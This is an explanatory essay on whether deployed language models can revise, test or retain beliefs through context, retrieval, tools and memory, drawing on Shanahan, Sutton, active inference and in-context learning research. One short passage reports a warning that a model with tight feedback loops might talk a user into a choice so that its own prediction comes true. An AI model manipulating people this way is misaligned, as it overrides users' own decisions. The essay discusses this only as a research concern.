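# Can deployed language models update or test their beliefs? What context, retrieval and tools change

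## What is fixed and what can change when a language model runs

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude around these models. What a model learned in training is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into predictions. Companies normally stop changing the weights before releasing a model, and some researchers conclude that a deployed model cannot revise its picture of the world or check it against anything. The weights are only one of the things that determine an answer, so judging that claim requires some knowledge of what happens while a model runs.

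### Training and inference

Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the network works through a very large body of text and at each point assigns probabilities to the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Each prediction receives a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and rises to 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The training procedure repeatedly shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss as it moves through the text. Later stages use example answers and human preferences to make the model behave like an assistant. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so the assistant's manner is not a separate layer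 that someone could remove.

After that, the developer freezes the weights. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference, and it does not change the weights, even over a million conversations about a new government. The developer can still train the model further and release a new version, but that is a separate step that using the model does not trigger.

### One question, step by step

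Suppose a user types, "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" The chat software puts the company's standing instructions, the system prompt, in front of the question and splits the whole text into tokens. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a list of values, a vector, from a table in its weights.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The attention part of each layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the query at one position matches the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In symbols, the result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. This is how the vector at "minister" picks up information from "prime". A second part of the layer transforms each vector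 separately, and the next layer repeats the process with its own matrices. The intermediate vectors are called the model's activations. As Liu, Wang and Zhao (2026) note in *Decode-Branch Transformers*, a layer applies the same matrices at every position, while the keys and values depend on the tokens so far.

The model uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule outside the network then picks one token. The rule may always take the most likely token, or it may draw at random, with a "temperature" setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. A single answer is therefore one sample from a distribution, and chance alone may explain why a model answers the same question differently on two occasions. Showing that new information changed a belief requires showing that the probabilities changed.

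If the rule picks "Keir", the software appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer input. The model then gives nearly all the probability to "Starmer". This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

Recomputing the keys and values for every earlier token at every step would waste computation, so the software stores them in a cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, describe two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and fills the cache. During decoding, it computes one new query per layer, reads all the stored keys and values, and appends one new entry per layer. A model of about 70 billion weights, with 80 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each and two bytes per number, needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 320 KiB, for every token. A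 prompt of 128,000 tokens therefore fills about 40 GiB. This cache changes from one conversation to the next, and it is substantial even compared with the weights, which take about 140 GB at the same precision.

| Part | While the model answers | When the conversation ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Context | Grows by a token per step, and by whole documents when a user or a tool adds them | Drops out of reach unless software stores it and puts it back |
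| Activations | New for every token | Disappear |
| Stored keys and values | Grow by one entry per layer per step | Disappear, or stay in memory to speed up later requests with the same opening text |

Reusing a cache in this way only saves computation, because the same text run through the same weights gives the same keys and values.

All of this fits into one expression. Write θ for the weights, x for the question, c for the rest of the context and y for the answer, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The model defines

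p_θ(y | x, c) = p_θ(y₁ | x, c) × p_θ(y₂ | x, c, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂) × …

*PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on running several models efficiently, uses the same factorisation, with one θ in every factor. Each chosen token is added to the context, so c grows while θ stays the same. A fixed function can return very different values for different inputs, so a model with frozen weights can give "Starmer" a high probability in one context and a negligible one in another. Researchers call such changes in-context learning.

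The context has a maximum size, called the context window, and anything outside it has no effect on the answer. Li and colleagues trace the window's growth from 1,000–2,000 tokens in early GPT-style models to 128,000 in Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for every current Claude model, enough for several long books.

### The knowledge cutoff

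A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt published by Anthropic, puts that model's cutoff at the end of May 2026. Anthropic lists June 2026 for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, after both cutoffs, so the weights of these models cannot reflect the change.

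The end of a model's knowledge is less sharp than a single cutoff date suggests. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to draft about 8,400 questions from news articles of 2021 to 2025. They checked the questions by hand and kept the 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. They then put these to a range of models, had DeepSeek-V3 score the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for the dates at which scores fell abruptly. xAI's Grok-4 scored about 1.7 until late 2024, which matches its declared cutoff of November 2024. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, averaging 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its knowledge was therefore thinner for almost two years before its declared cutoff of January 2025. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the measured cutoff of September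 2023 was ten months before the declared one. Pęzik and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this method. Developers train some models to decline questions about recent events, and a refusal is hard to tell from ignorance. Grok-4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% around its cutoff.

*Dated Data* (2024) traced part of the mismatch to web archives that contain much material older than the archive's date, and to failures in removing duplicates.

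Models are also unreliable about their own training cutoffs. When asked directly, Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. Models also often give outdated information without warning. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 about workers with a certain level of lead in their blood, its advice relied on older American thresholds and did not mention a stricter European limit from February 2024. The weights alone do not reliably indicate which facts are out of date, so an outside source has to supply at least today's date, and usually the newer fact as well.

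### The bare model and the system around it

That outside supply comes from software. The bare model, meaning the network and its weights, only maps a text to probabilities for the next token. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan illustrates this with a fictional assistant called BOT. When a user asks BOT which country lies south of Rwanda, software places the question at the end of a short script in which a knowledgeable assistant answers a human's questions, and the model continues the script. The surrounding system also handles the turn-taking between user and assistant.

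According to Lin, present systems also add system prompts, safety filters, document retrieval, external memory and connections to other programs. When an assistant "searches the web", the model produces text in a format that the software recognises as a search request. The software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model then predicts the next token as before. The system as a whole takes in information from outside, so a statement such as "it has no access to the world" can be true of the model alone but false of the system that contains it.

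Companies use the context to supply facts missing from a model's weights. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for a little under three weeks because of American export controls. The suspension came after Opus 5's cutoff, so Anthropic describes it in that model's system prompt and adds that the model has the information "only from this notice". The programmer Simon Willison reports that the earlier prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was the current president, because without that line the model would answer that he was not. Anthropic dropped the line for version 4.7, whose cutoff was a year after the inauguration, late enough for the weights to contain the fact.

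### What counts as a belief

A working definition of a model's belief is what the model states or acts on as true in a given context, together with the probability it assigns. This definition is based on what researchers can measure. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe a model's answers to a question and its choice of actions. They define a shift in belief as the change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c) when context c is added. They warn that an internal state might differ from both the answer and the action.

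Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models have stable beliefs behind their answers or whether the answers depend too much on wording. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 different questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions or bets. From one group of answers they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other group. They also required that a higher number always make the matching decision more likely, because without this constraint the number could encode almost any behaviour. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time.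 Weaker models did much worse. This suggests that strong models have beliefs, in the working sense, that persist across phrasings, at least for yes-or-no questions like these.

Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred belief changes as a model reasons through a case. This supports attributing a belief to a model in a particular context, as the expression p_θ(y | x, c) does, rather than to the weights alone.

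Theories of mind disagree about whether any of this is belief in the full sense. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that theories which define belief by dispositions to behave can grant beliefs to systems of this kind, while a theory modelled on human cognition may not. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs". There is a practical reason to leave the question open. Shanahan holds that nothing counts as a belief about the world unless its holder can update beliefs in the light of evidence. Making that part of the definition would settle in advance whether language models can revise their beliefs, which experiments should decide.

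### Update, test and retention

An update is a change in a belief caused by new information. A test is an action whose result could show a belief to be wrong. Retention means that an update lasts after the context in which it happened has ended. People treat the three as one when they say that someone "learned" something, but in a language model they do not always occur together, as the question about the prime minister shows.

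A user asks Claude Opus 5 who the UK prime minister is, with web search switched off. The model's weights make Keir Starmer the most likely answer, and the model names him. Anthropic instructs it to add that such information may be out of date. The belief is false after 20 July 2026, and so far the model has not updated or tested it, or retained anything new.

Next, the user pastes in a news report, Elizabeth Schumacher's *UK: Andy Burnham takes office as seventh PM in 10 years* (2026). The context now contains the new name, and if the model answers "Burnham" because of it, the model has updated, although its weights have not changed. The system has not tested anything, because the user supplied the report without any action by the system. A convincing forgery could have changed the probabilities in the same way, so an update does not guarantee a truer belief.

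Then the system looks up the British government's page for the office-holder, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*. This tests the belief the model has just taken from the report, because the page could have contradicted it by naming Starmer or somebody else. The page gives 20 July 2026 as the date Burnham became prime minister, so the belief survives. The page also joins the context as further evidence, which may raise the probability of "Burnham" a little more. If the system had gone to the page straight after its first answer, the test would have refuted the belief about Starmer. The model might still have failed to update, and repeated the old name after reading the page.

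The next day the user opens a new conversation and asks again, still without search. Although the model really did update the day before, it now answers Starmer, because the report and the official page are no longer in the context and the weights have not changed.

A product with a memory feature can behave differently. If the software saved a note about Burnham and places it in the new context, the system has retained the update, although the model itself has not. In August 2026, memory was on by default in Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise organisations, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Two people could therefore ask the same weights who the prime minister is at the same time and get different answers. With search on, both would probably get the right name, because the system would look it up, and it could do so every time without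 retaining anything.

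## The claim that a language model cannot check or revise its beliefs

A model with the same weights can give the name Keir Starmer in one conversation and Andy Burnham in another, depending on the context. General claims that language models cannot learn after release tend to leave this out. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025), a book arguing that systems such as ChatGPT have minds, quotes a typical example from the computer scientist Cal Newport. He wrote that ChatGPT keeps no lasting state, does not adjust a picture of its surroundings when new information arrives, and does not remember earlier conversations. Any one of these claims could be true while the others were false.

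Three more careful arguments support the same conclusion. Murray Shanahan argues from what it takes to have a belief, a group of neuroscientists and philosophers from how animals learn, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton from what any agent needs to improve. Their premises differ, so a reply that defeats one argument may not apply to the others.

### Belief and access to the world

In a paper written in December 2022 and published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024, Shanahan compares a bare language model with Bob, a person who says that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. Bob can check this by going to look, consulting Wikipedia, asking somebody who knows, thinking it through or debating it with friends. All of these rely on standards outside Bob that could show him to be wrong. A bare model only computes which words are likely to come next. It completes "The country to the south of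 Rwanda is" with "Burundi" in the same way that it completes "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little". Nobody would say that the second completion shows knowledge of a fact, and Shanahan sees no reason to say so of the first.

The argument's first premise is that something has beliefs about the shared world only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from that world. This is a general ability, so failing to correct one mistaken belief would not disqualify anyone. The second premise is that a bare model cannot check its words against external reality or any other outside standard, such as agreement with other speakers. It follows that a bare model has no beliefs about the world in the full sense.

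Shanahan considers the reply that training may have produced internal mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs. He answers that such mechanisms cannot by themselves be sensitive to whether a predicted sentence is true, and that an encyclopedia also contains knowledge without believing anything. If he means that nothing inside a model can correlate with truth, he goes too far, because training on mostly accurate text could produce such a correlation. But he is right about facts that change after training. Given the same text, a model with a cutoff in May 2026 assigns "Starmer" the same probability on 19 July as on 21 July, the day after Burnham took office.

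Shanahan then considers a system that regularly consults Wikipedia, as Google's dialogue system LaMDA already consulted outside sources, and also uses a technique for editing individual facts in the model's weights. He asks whether this would amount to updating beliefs on evidence, and answers that the question is now about the whole system rather than the model. The model is still a sequence predictor, but he concedes that talk of belief becomes more compelling for the system as a whole. He still argues that when a person looks up Burundi, more changes than a distribution over words, because people share a world and a way of life with other speakers. That is a reason to use the word "belief" carefully, but it does not show that Wikipedia cannot correct the system.

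Shanahan imagines a system that forms hypotheses about an image, verifies them, perhaps by asking a human, and then trains its language model to stop making the false ones. He would find it less problematic to say that such a system has beliefs. Most image systems at the time used frozen models, and one of these might say "dog" because it detected a kennel. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model scores how useful an action such as finding a sponge would be, and a separate module uses the robot's sensors to score whether the action is possible. The sensors can therefore rule out an action that the language model rates highly, but the language model itself does not change.

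In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects some readers' interpretation of his earlier paper as saying that chatbots are merely next-token predictors and could never have beliefs. He says his subject is the proper use of words, and he describes a scale on which the need for caution with words like "belief" gradually lessens, from the bare model to simple chatbots, systems that take in images, systems that fetch web pages or run code, and finally systems with a physical or virtual body. A simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot, look inside and report whether it is full. For Shanahan, the word "belief" has its original use in situations like checking the pot, where somebody finds something out and then speaks and acts differently.

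On this account, an assistant with web search can already check its beliefs much better than the bare model can. How well it can check also depends on the belief. It can look up who the prime minister is, but it cannot find out whether the pot on a user's stove is full. Showing that a bare model is cut off from the world therefore does not establish what a deployed product can find out.

### The loop from action to perception

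The second argument comes from active inference, a theory of how brains and other living systems work. According to the theory, an organism carries a generative model, a set of probabilities for what causes its sensations and what it will sense next. The organism tries to keep surprise low, either by changing its model or by acting. *Active Inference for Learning and Development in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents* gives the example of turning one's head towards an unknown noise.

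Surprise has a precise meaning here. For an observation o it is −ln p(o), the same formula as the loss in a language model's pretraining. An organism usually cannot calculate this directly, because it would have to consider every possible hidden cause of the observation. The theory replaces it with a quantity called free energy:

F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

Here s stands for the hidden causes, q(s) for the organism's current estimate of them, and p(s | o) for the estimate it should have after the observation. The KL term measures the gap between the two estimates and is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Better perception shrinks the gap, learning changes the model so that observations like this one become less surprising, and action changes what the organism observes next.

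In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues use the theory to contrast organisms with generative AI. An animal has to predict and control the sensory consequences of its own actions, so it constantly tests its model by living, whereas a language model learns passively from text that others wrote. In their view, genuine understanding needs a solid basis that comes only from learning actively, by intervening in the world and seeing what follows.

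Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, accept the theory but dispute how large the contrast is. They compare training to perception, since in both a system adjusts a generative model to reduce prediction error. To show how strange a language model's input is, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an earlier post on the same ideas, places the model in a second cave, where it can learn about reality only by listening to the people in Plato's cave. Kulveit and colleagues also count a model's outputs as actions, because people publish its text on the web, carry out plans it suggested, feed its output into other software and pick up ideas from it. These uses change the world a little, and some of the changes end up in text that later models train on.

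Kulveit and colleagues conclude that current models lack a fast connection from the effects of their outputs back to themselves. Suppose a chatbot gives somebody a cake recipe and the cake collapses. The cook complains on a forum, and a year later the complaint is in the training data of the next model. This feedback loop is slow, and the later model may have no way to connect the complaint with the earlier advice. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues add that successive models must be similar enough for one to identify with the next.

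Kulveit and colleagues allow that a model can get feedback on its actions sooner, through in-context learning, live web search or a training environment that rewards actions. The cook might return to the same conversation within the hour and describe the collapsed cake, and the model could then suggest less baking powder. They call this a minimal version of the loop because nothing that happens in deployment feeds into the model's later training. They expected developers to tighten the loop by training new models on published AI output, by fine-tuning on users' conversations or, most tightly, by updating the model continuously as people use it.

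A chat with a returning cook therefore closes the loop if only the model's next answer has to change. If the weights have to change, the loop stays open until the next round of training.

A tighter loop would not necessarily make beliefs more accurate either. In active inference, an organism can also reduce its prediction error by changing the world to match its prediction, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that language models with tight loops might learn to do the same. If an assistant predicts which of two holidays a user will choose and then talks the user into choosing it, the prediction comes true without having been tested. A similar problem arises within the context window, where the model's own output becomes part of its input. If a model rereads its earlier guess and agrees with it, that agreement is not new evidence for the guess.

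### Predictions that leave no surprise

Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. He received the 2024 Turing Award for this work. His argument against language models became widely known through Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*.

Sutton holds that knowledge consists of statements about an agent's stream of experience, such as what will happen if it takes a certain action. The agent can therefore compare these statements with what happens next and correct them as it goes. He argues that a language model has learned to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. When the model is in use, the next token is its own action, so the probability it assigns to that token is not a prediction of how the world will respond.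 He adds that ordinary conversation has no "ground truth", because nothing in it defines the right thing to say or shows whether the model said it.

Patel objected that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to reply. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but denied that its answer was a prediction in any substantive sense. He said that if the user then replied differently, the model would not be surprised and would not adjust.

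Sutton has long argued that an AI should check its own knowledge. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) proposed that an AI can build up knowledge and keep it in order only as far as it is able to check what it knows without human help. He was criticizing the large hand-built databases of the time, which contained statements such as "Birds have wings" but could not check them. The essay also shows that a system may verify only some of its knowledge. The chess computer Deep Blue checked each possible move by searching through the positions that could follow, but it could not check the human-tuned formula it used to score those positions. The backgammon program TD-Gammon did assess and improve its own scoring.

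Part of the 2025 argument accurately describes how deployed models work. After release, a network can still assign probabilities to a user's words, but the software does not normally compute a loss from them, so surprising text no longer changes the weights as it did in training.

Unexpected words still enter the context and change the probabilities of the words that follow. If the model wrote down a forecast earlier in the conversation, the forecast and the outcome are both in the text, and attention can connect them. Sutton's statement that a model will make no changes, whatever happens, is therefore true of the weights but false if a change in behaviour counts.

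He makes an exception for mathematics. He says a system can have the goal of finding a proof because working out the consequences of assumptions requires computation, while learning about the empirical world requires experience. He also sees no reason in principle why starting from human knowledge must be harmful, but he thinks researchers who start there usually fail to move beyond it.

In a later podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interviewer pointed out that assistants store memories about their users and learn in context. Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." Javed, his former student and the co-founder of his company, granted that new context changes a model's state and so its next prediction, and that information may be stored in the state as well as in the weights. He insisted only that the weights must be able to change too, which is a narrower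 position than the claim that nothing changes. He and Sutton hope to make the weights changeable with new learning algorithms.

### Changing course within a conversation

Patel's main reply in 2025 was that models change direction as they work. A model solving a mathematics problem may try one approach, write that it is the wrong way to think about the problem, and start again with another. In response, Sutton repeated that models have no meaningful prediction of what comes next, but he did not explain why the change of approach should not count.

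Smolin and Wilder measured a shift in belief during reasoning, which is better evidence than a description of one model's reasoning. They let models reason about a case for a while, split the reasoning into separate continuations from the same point, and measured the belief in each independently.

But this kind of reasoning adds no outside information, because the model is responding to its own sentences. That can be enough in mathematics, for which Sutton already makes an exception, since if two lines contradict each other, one must be wrong regardless of where they came from. Reasoning alone would not tell a model that Burnham had replaced Starmer after its cutoff. Patel's example answers the claim that models cannot revise anything, but it does not answer Shanahan's point about external reality or Pezzulo and colleagues' argument about acting and observing the result. A programming assistant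 that runs its code, reads an error message and changes the code would be a better example for answering both, because the computer could have returned a different result.

The following month, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel gave what he considered the best version of Sutton's position. In this version, companies use most of a language model's computing power to run it in deployment, when it learns nothing. Patel accepts this and calls the lack of continual learning a genuine gap. But he sees something like human continual learning inside the context window, and suspects some form of training during use could extend it.

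He also answers the point about ground truth by noting that developers now train models with rewards for solving mathematics problems correctly and writing working programs, tasks that have right answers. This rebuts the idea that language models only learn to imitate people. It is a weaker reply to the rest of Sutton's case, because humans design the tasks and the training ends before the model reaches its users. The two men largely agree about what happens after that.

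In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Sutton for a form of essentialism, in which a critic infers that a model can never do something because it lacks a certain feature, and keeps to that conclusion even when the model does it. This is a fair criticism of the claim that models do not change when something unexpected happens, since anyone can watch one change, but it doesn't refute the equally observable claim that the model has lost the correction by the next day. The discussion of his article contains a more useful suggestion, that a whole system could learn continually even if the language model inside it never learns.

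### Whether text can serve as evidence

Cappelen and Dever first reply to Shanahan by pointing out that many people are dogmatic, biased and uninterested in evidence, yet still have beliefs. This would refute the claim that believers must always update well. But Shanahan requires only that they be able to update, and even a very dogmatic person can look into a pot and see that it is empty. The comparison therefore supports the view that a language model has beliefs only if the model has some ability to update that it uses badly.

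To show that it has, they report a conversation about marbles. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that somebody had drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT put its confidence that the marble was red at 99.9%. They then told it that the marble was small, and it lowered the figure to 0%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

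P(red | small) = (0 × 0.999) / (0 × 0.999 + 1 × 0.001) = 0

When asked the marble's colour, ChatGPT said it was "highly likely" to be blue, even though blue was the only possibility left. Cappelen and Dever attribute this to excessive caution.

The example shows that a chatbot can revise an answer, but it is weak evidence of anything more. It is a single conversation, and the new information logically determined the answer, so ChatGPT did not have to weigh uncertain clues against each other. Its weights also did not favour any particular colour for this marble, whereas they do favour Starmer as prime minister. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports systematic measurements across five model families, in which larger and more capable models followed Bayes' theorem more closely.

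Cappelen and Dever answer a sceptic who might say that ChatGPT received only more text, and no evidence about marbles, by arguing that people encounter facts when they hear about them from others. On their view, the model is in contact with the world through what people write, as humans are through their sense organs. They draw on externalism, a tradition in the philosophy of language which holds that words get their meaning partly from causal links between speakers and things. A text written by people with such links is also connected to those things.

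This is right but incomplete. A historian who works entirely from letters still has evidence about the past, because an honest and competent author would have written something else if the facts had been different. The marble conversation has no such safeguard, and ChatGPT would have given the same answers with the same probabilities if there had been no bag and no marbles. Text can therefore give a model evidence, but the model needs some way to tell a dependable report from an invented one.

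People often check their beliefs by comparing one sense with another. Someone who doubts their eyes can touch the object, and a sceptic might think that a system with only text cannot cross-check. Cappelen and Dever reply that further testimony can relieve a doubt about earlier testimony, and that having five senses will not reassure a person who doubts all evidence.

A system can cross-check a belief without several senses, as long as its sources can go wrong separately. Suppose that Starmer and Burnham seem equally likely to be prime minister, and that a news report naming Burnham is four times as likely to appear if he holds the office as if he does not. The report raises his probability from 50% to 80%. A second report of the same quality, from a journalist who checked independently, raises it to about 94%. If the second outlet copied the first, the probability stays at 80%. Sight and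 touch can usually go wrong separately, and so can two newsrooms with their own reporters.

Obtaining the second report requires an action, and a bare model cannot act. A simple chatbot can ask the user, but the user may be the source in doubt. A system with web search can look for another source, but the outcome depends on whether it decides to look and how independent the page it finds is. The reply therefore succeeds for systems with search but, as Shanahan would expect, does not affect his point about the bare model.

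Cappelen and Dever also consider the demand that a believer be able to get beyond the evidence and compare it with the world itself. They think this is either trivial or impossible. Anyone can check the colour of a bird by looking again, but another look only provides more evidence, and nobody can compare evidence with a world they have no evidence about. If so, a language model does not fail as a believer merely because all its checks arrive as text. A fair standard for both machines and humans is whether they can take an action whose result could have contradicted their beliefs.

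None of these replies deals with memory. Once the conversation about the marbles ends, a chatbot without stored notes retains nothing from it, and Cappelen and Dever do not claim otherwise.

### Dividing the claim into four

The phrase "cannot check or revise its beliefs" covers several different claims, so the arguments and replies often address different ones. Four of these claims can be tested separately.

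| Claim | Where it appears | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights do not change | Sutton's answer about memory and in-context learning | A product whose weights change because of how people use it |
| Nothing outside the model can correct it | Shanahan, about the bare model | A false answer that becomes a true one after the system consults a source |
| Failed predictions change nothing | Sutton, in conversation with Patel | A system that acts differently after its forecast turns out wrong |
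| Nothing learned is kept | Newport, as quoted by Cappelen and Dever | A correction that affects a later conversation without the user repeating it |

The weights of most deployed language models do not change during use. The models' answers also depend on context, so fixed weights do not show that the models cannot check or revise their beliefs, although this is the usual argument for that claim. Changing the weights would not guarantee correction by outside evidence either, since a company could retrain a model every night on nothing but the model's own output.

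Outside information can correct a model's answer only if some channel brings in information that depends on the facts, and that information raises the probability of the true answer. A search engine provides the channel, but a model might read the right page and still give the answer it would have given without it. An experimenter can separate the two failures by first checking whether the system found a good source, then comparing its answers with and without that source in the context.

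A natural way to test whether a system responds to failed predictions is to have it write down what it expects, for example that a program will pass its tests, and then show it either a pass or a failure. If its next action has the same probabilities in both cases, the failure had no effect. A stricter test keeps the result the same and varies the prediction, which shows whether the system responds to the mismatch or only to the latest message.

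Testing the claim that a system keeps nothing between conversations requires a second conversation. The experimenter corrects the system in one session, then opens another and asks a question that depends on the correction. If the answers have the same probabilities as they would have had without the first session, the system has retained nothing from it. If the probabilities differ, the experimenter can delete the system's stored notes and ask again to see whether the correction was in the notes or in the weights.

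## Updating in context while the weights stay fixed

Sutton's point that a deployed model's weights never change does not rule out learning, because a network can learn without changing its weights. Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved this in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* for recurrent networks, which feed some of their own signals back in as input at the next step. Such a network, with constant weights, can approximate the learning algorithms that other networks use to adjust their weights.

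### Learning in the activations

In the simplest case, a network has one connection, which multiplies an input by a weight W. A learning rule normally computes a new W from the input, the output, the error and the old W. Because that rule is a function, a second neural network can approximate it. In the design described in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), the second network computes the new W and feeds it back as the old W for the next step. A unit that multiplies the input by W replaces the adjustable connection. W still changes after every example, but it is now a signal inside the network, and the fixed weights hold the learning rule. *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (Younger, Conwell and Cotter, 1999) compares these circulating signals to short-term memory.

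Building such a network by hand requires a learning rule. In 2001 Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell used ordinary training to find one. They used the 16 functions that take two true-or-false inputs and return one true-or-false result, such as AND and XOR. The network worked through 256 random inputs for one function, then 256 for another, and so on. At each step it also received the correct answer to the previous input, but not to the current one, which it could have copied. It could do well only by quickly working out which function applied. On new sequences after training, its error jumped whenever a new function began and fell again within about ten steps. That is close to the best possible, because random inputs take about eight draws on average to show all four combinations of two true-or-false values. The network's memory cells held a four-digit binary code for the current function.

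Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, did the same with quadratic functions that had six random coefficients, and the trained network could approximate a new function after about 35 examples. Older kinds of recurrent network failed even on 14 of the simple logical functions. Only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has cells built to hold a value over many steps, succeeded.

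Today's language models are transformers, which have no loops of this kind, but their stored keys and values do a similar job.

This type of training also favours Bayesian learning. Suppose a network is trained on sequences from many sources with the logarithmic loss used in pretraining. Its average loss is lowest if, after any given beginning, it predicts each symbol with the frequency at which that symbol follows that beginning across all the sources. Bayes' rule gives the same figure when the starting probability of each source is its share of the training data. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out this connection in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* and describe the network's memory as tracking sufficient statistics, the few quantities that contain everything relevant in the data so far. For coin flips, these are the numbers of heads and tails. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues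 (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on prediction tasks and on gambling tasks with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like ideal Bayesian ones, and their computations were similar enough for one kind of agent to approximately simulate the other.

### In-context learning as inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) argues that training on ordinary text can have a similar effect to training on streams of small logic puzzles, because each document keeps to one subject and form. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model has to infer the kind of document from its opening to predict such text well. If a prompt then reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the same ability leads GPT-3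 to make "Polish" the most likely next word.

In symbols, with c for the context and y for what comes next,

p(y | c) = Σ_h p(y | h, c) p(h | c)

Each h is a hypothesis about what generated the text, which Xie and colleagues call a concept. The factor p(y | h, c) is the prediction the model would make if h were true. The factor p(h | c) is the posterior, the probability of h given the evidence in the context. Both factors change with the context while the weights stay fixed. The formula applies equally if h is a fact about the world, such as who holds an office.

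Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the right concept becomes far more likely than the wrong ones as examples accumulate. After n examples, the likelihood of a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n × r), where r is the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the wrong and right concepts give the text, averaged over the examples. If r settles at −0.5, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's relative likelihood to 0.7% and twenty reduce it to 0.005%. But prompts differ from ordinary documents. In a real biography, "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". This mismatch adds some error with each example, so the proof requires each example to provide more information about the concept than the mismatch obscures.

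The proof also assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of simple random processes, that the model has learned their distribution perfectly, and that the right concept is among those in the training data. Real language is far messier than this. Xie and colleagues built an artificial dataset with this structure, and both transformers and LSTMs trained on it learned from examples in the prompt. They did better with more examples and with longer ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to large models in practical settings, and notes that in-context learning covers much more than prompts made of worked examples.

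### A coin with two possible biases

A small case shows what exact updating would look like. A coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it five times and gets heads, heads, tails, heads, heads. The probability of this sequence is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.08192 if the coin is biased and 0.5⁵ = 0.03125 if it is fair. The posterior for bias is therefore

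0.08192 / (0.08192 + 0.03125) ≈ 0.72

Updating after each flip gives the same answer. A head is 1.6 times as likely from the biased coin as from the fair one, and a tail is 0.4 times as likely, so each flip multiplies the odds by one of these numbers.

| Evidence so far | Odds, biased to fair | Probability of bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 1.60 | 0.62 |
| Heads, heads | 2.56 | 0.72 |
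| Heads, heads, tails | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Heads, heads, tails, heads | 1.64 | 0.62 |
| Heads, heads, tails, heads, heads | 2.62 | 0.72 |

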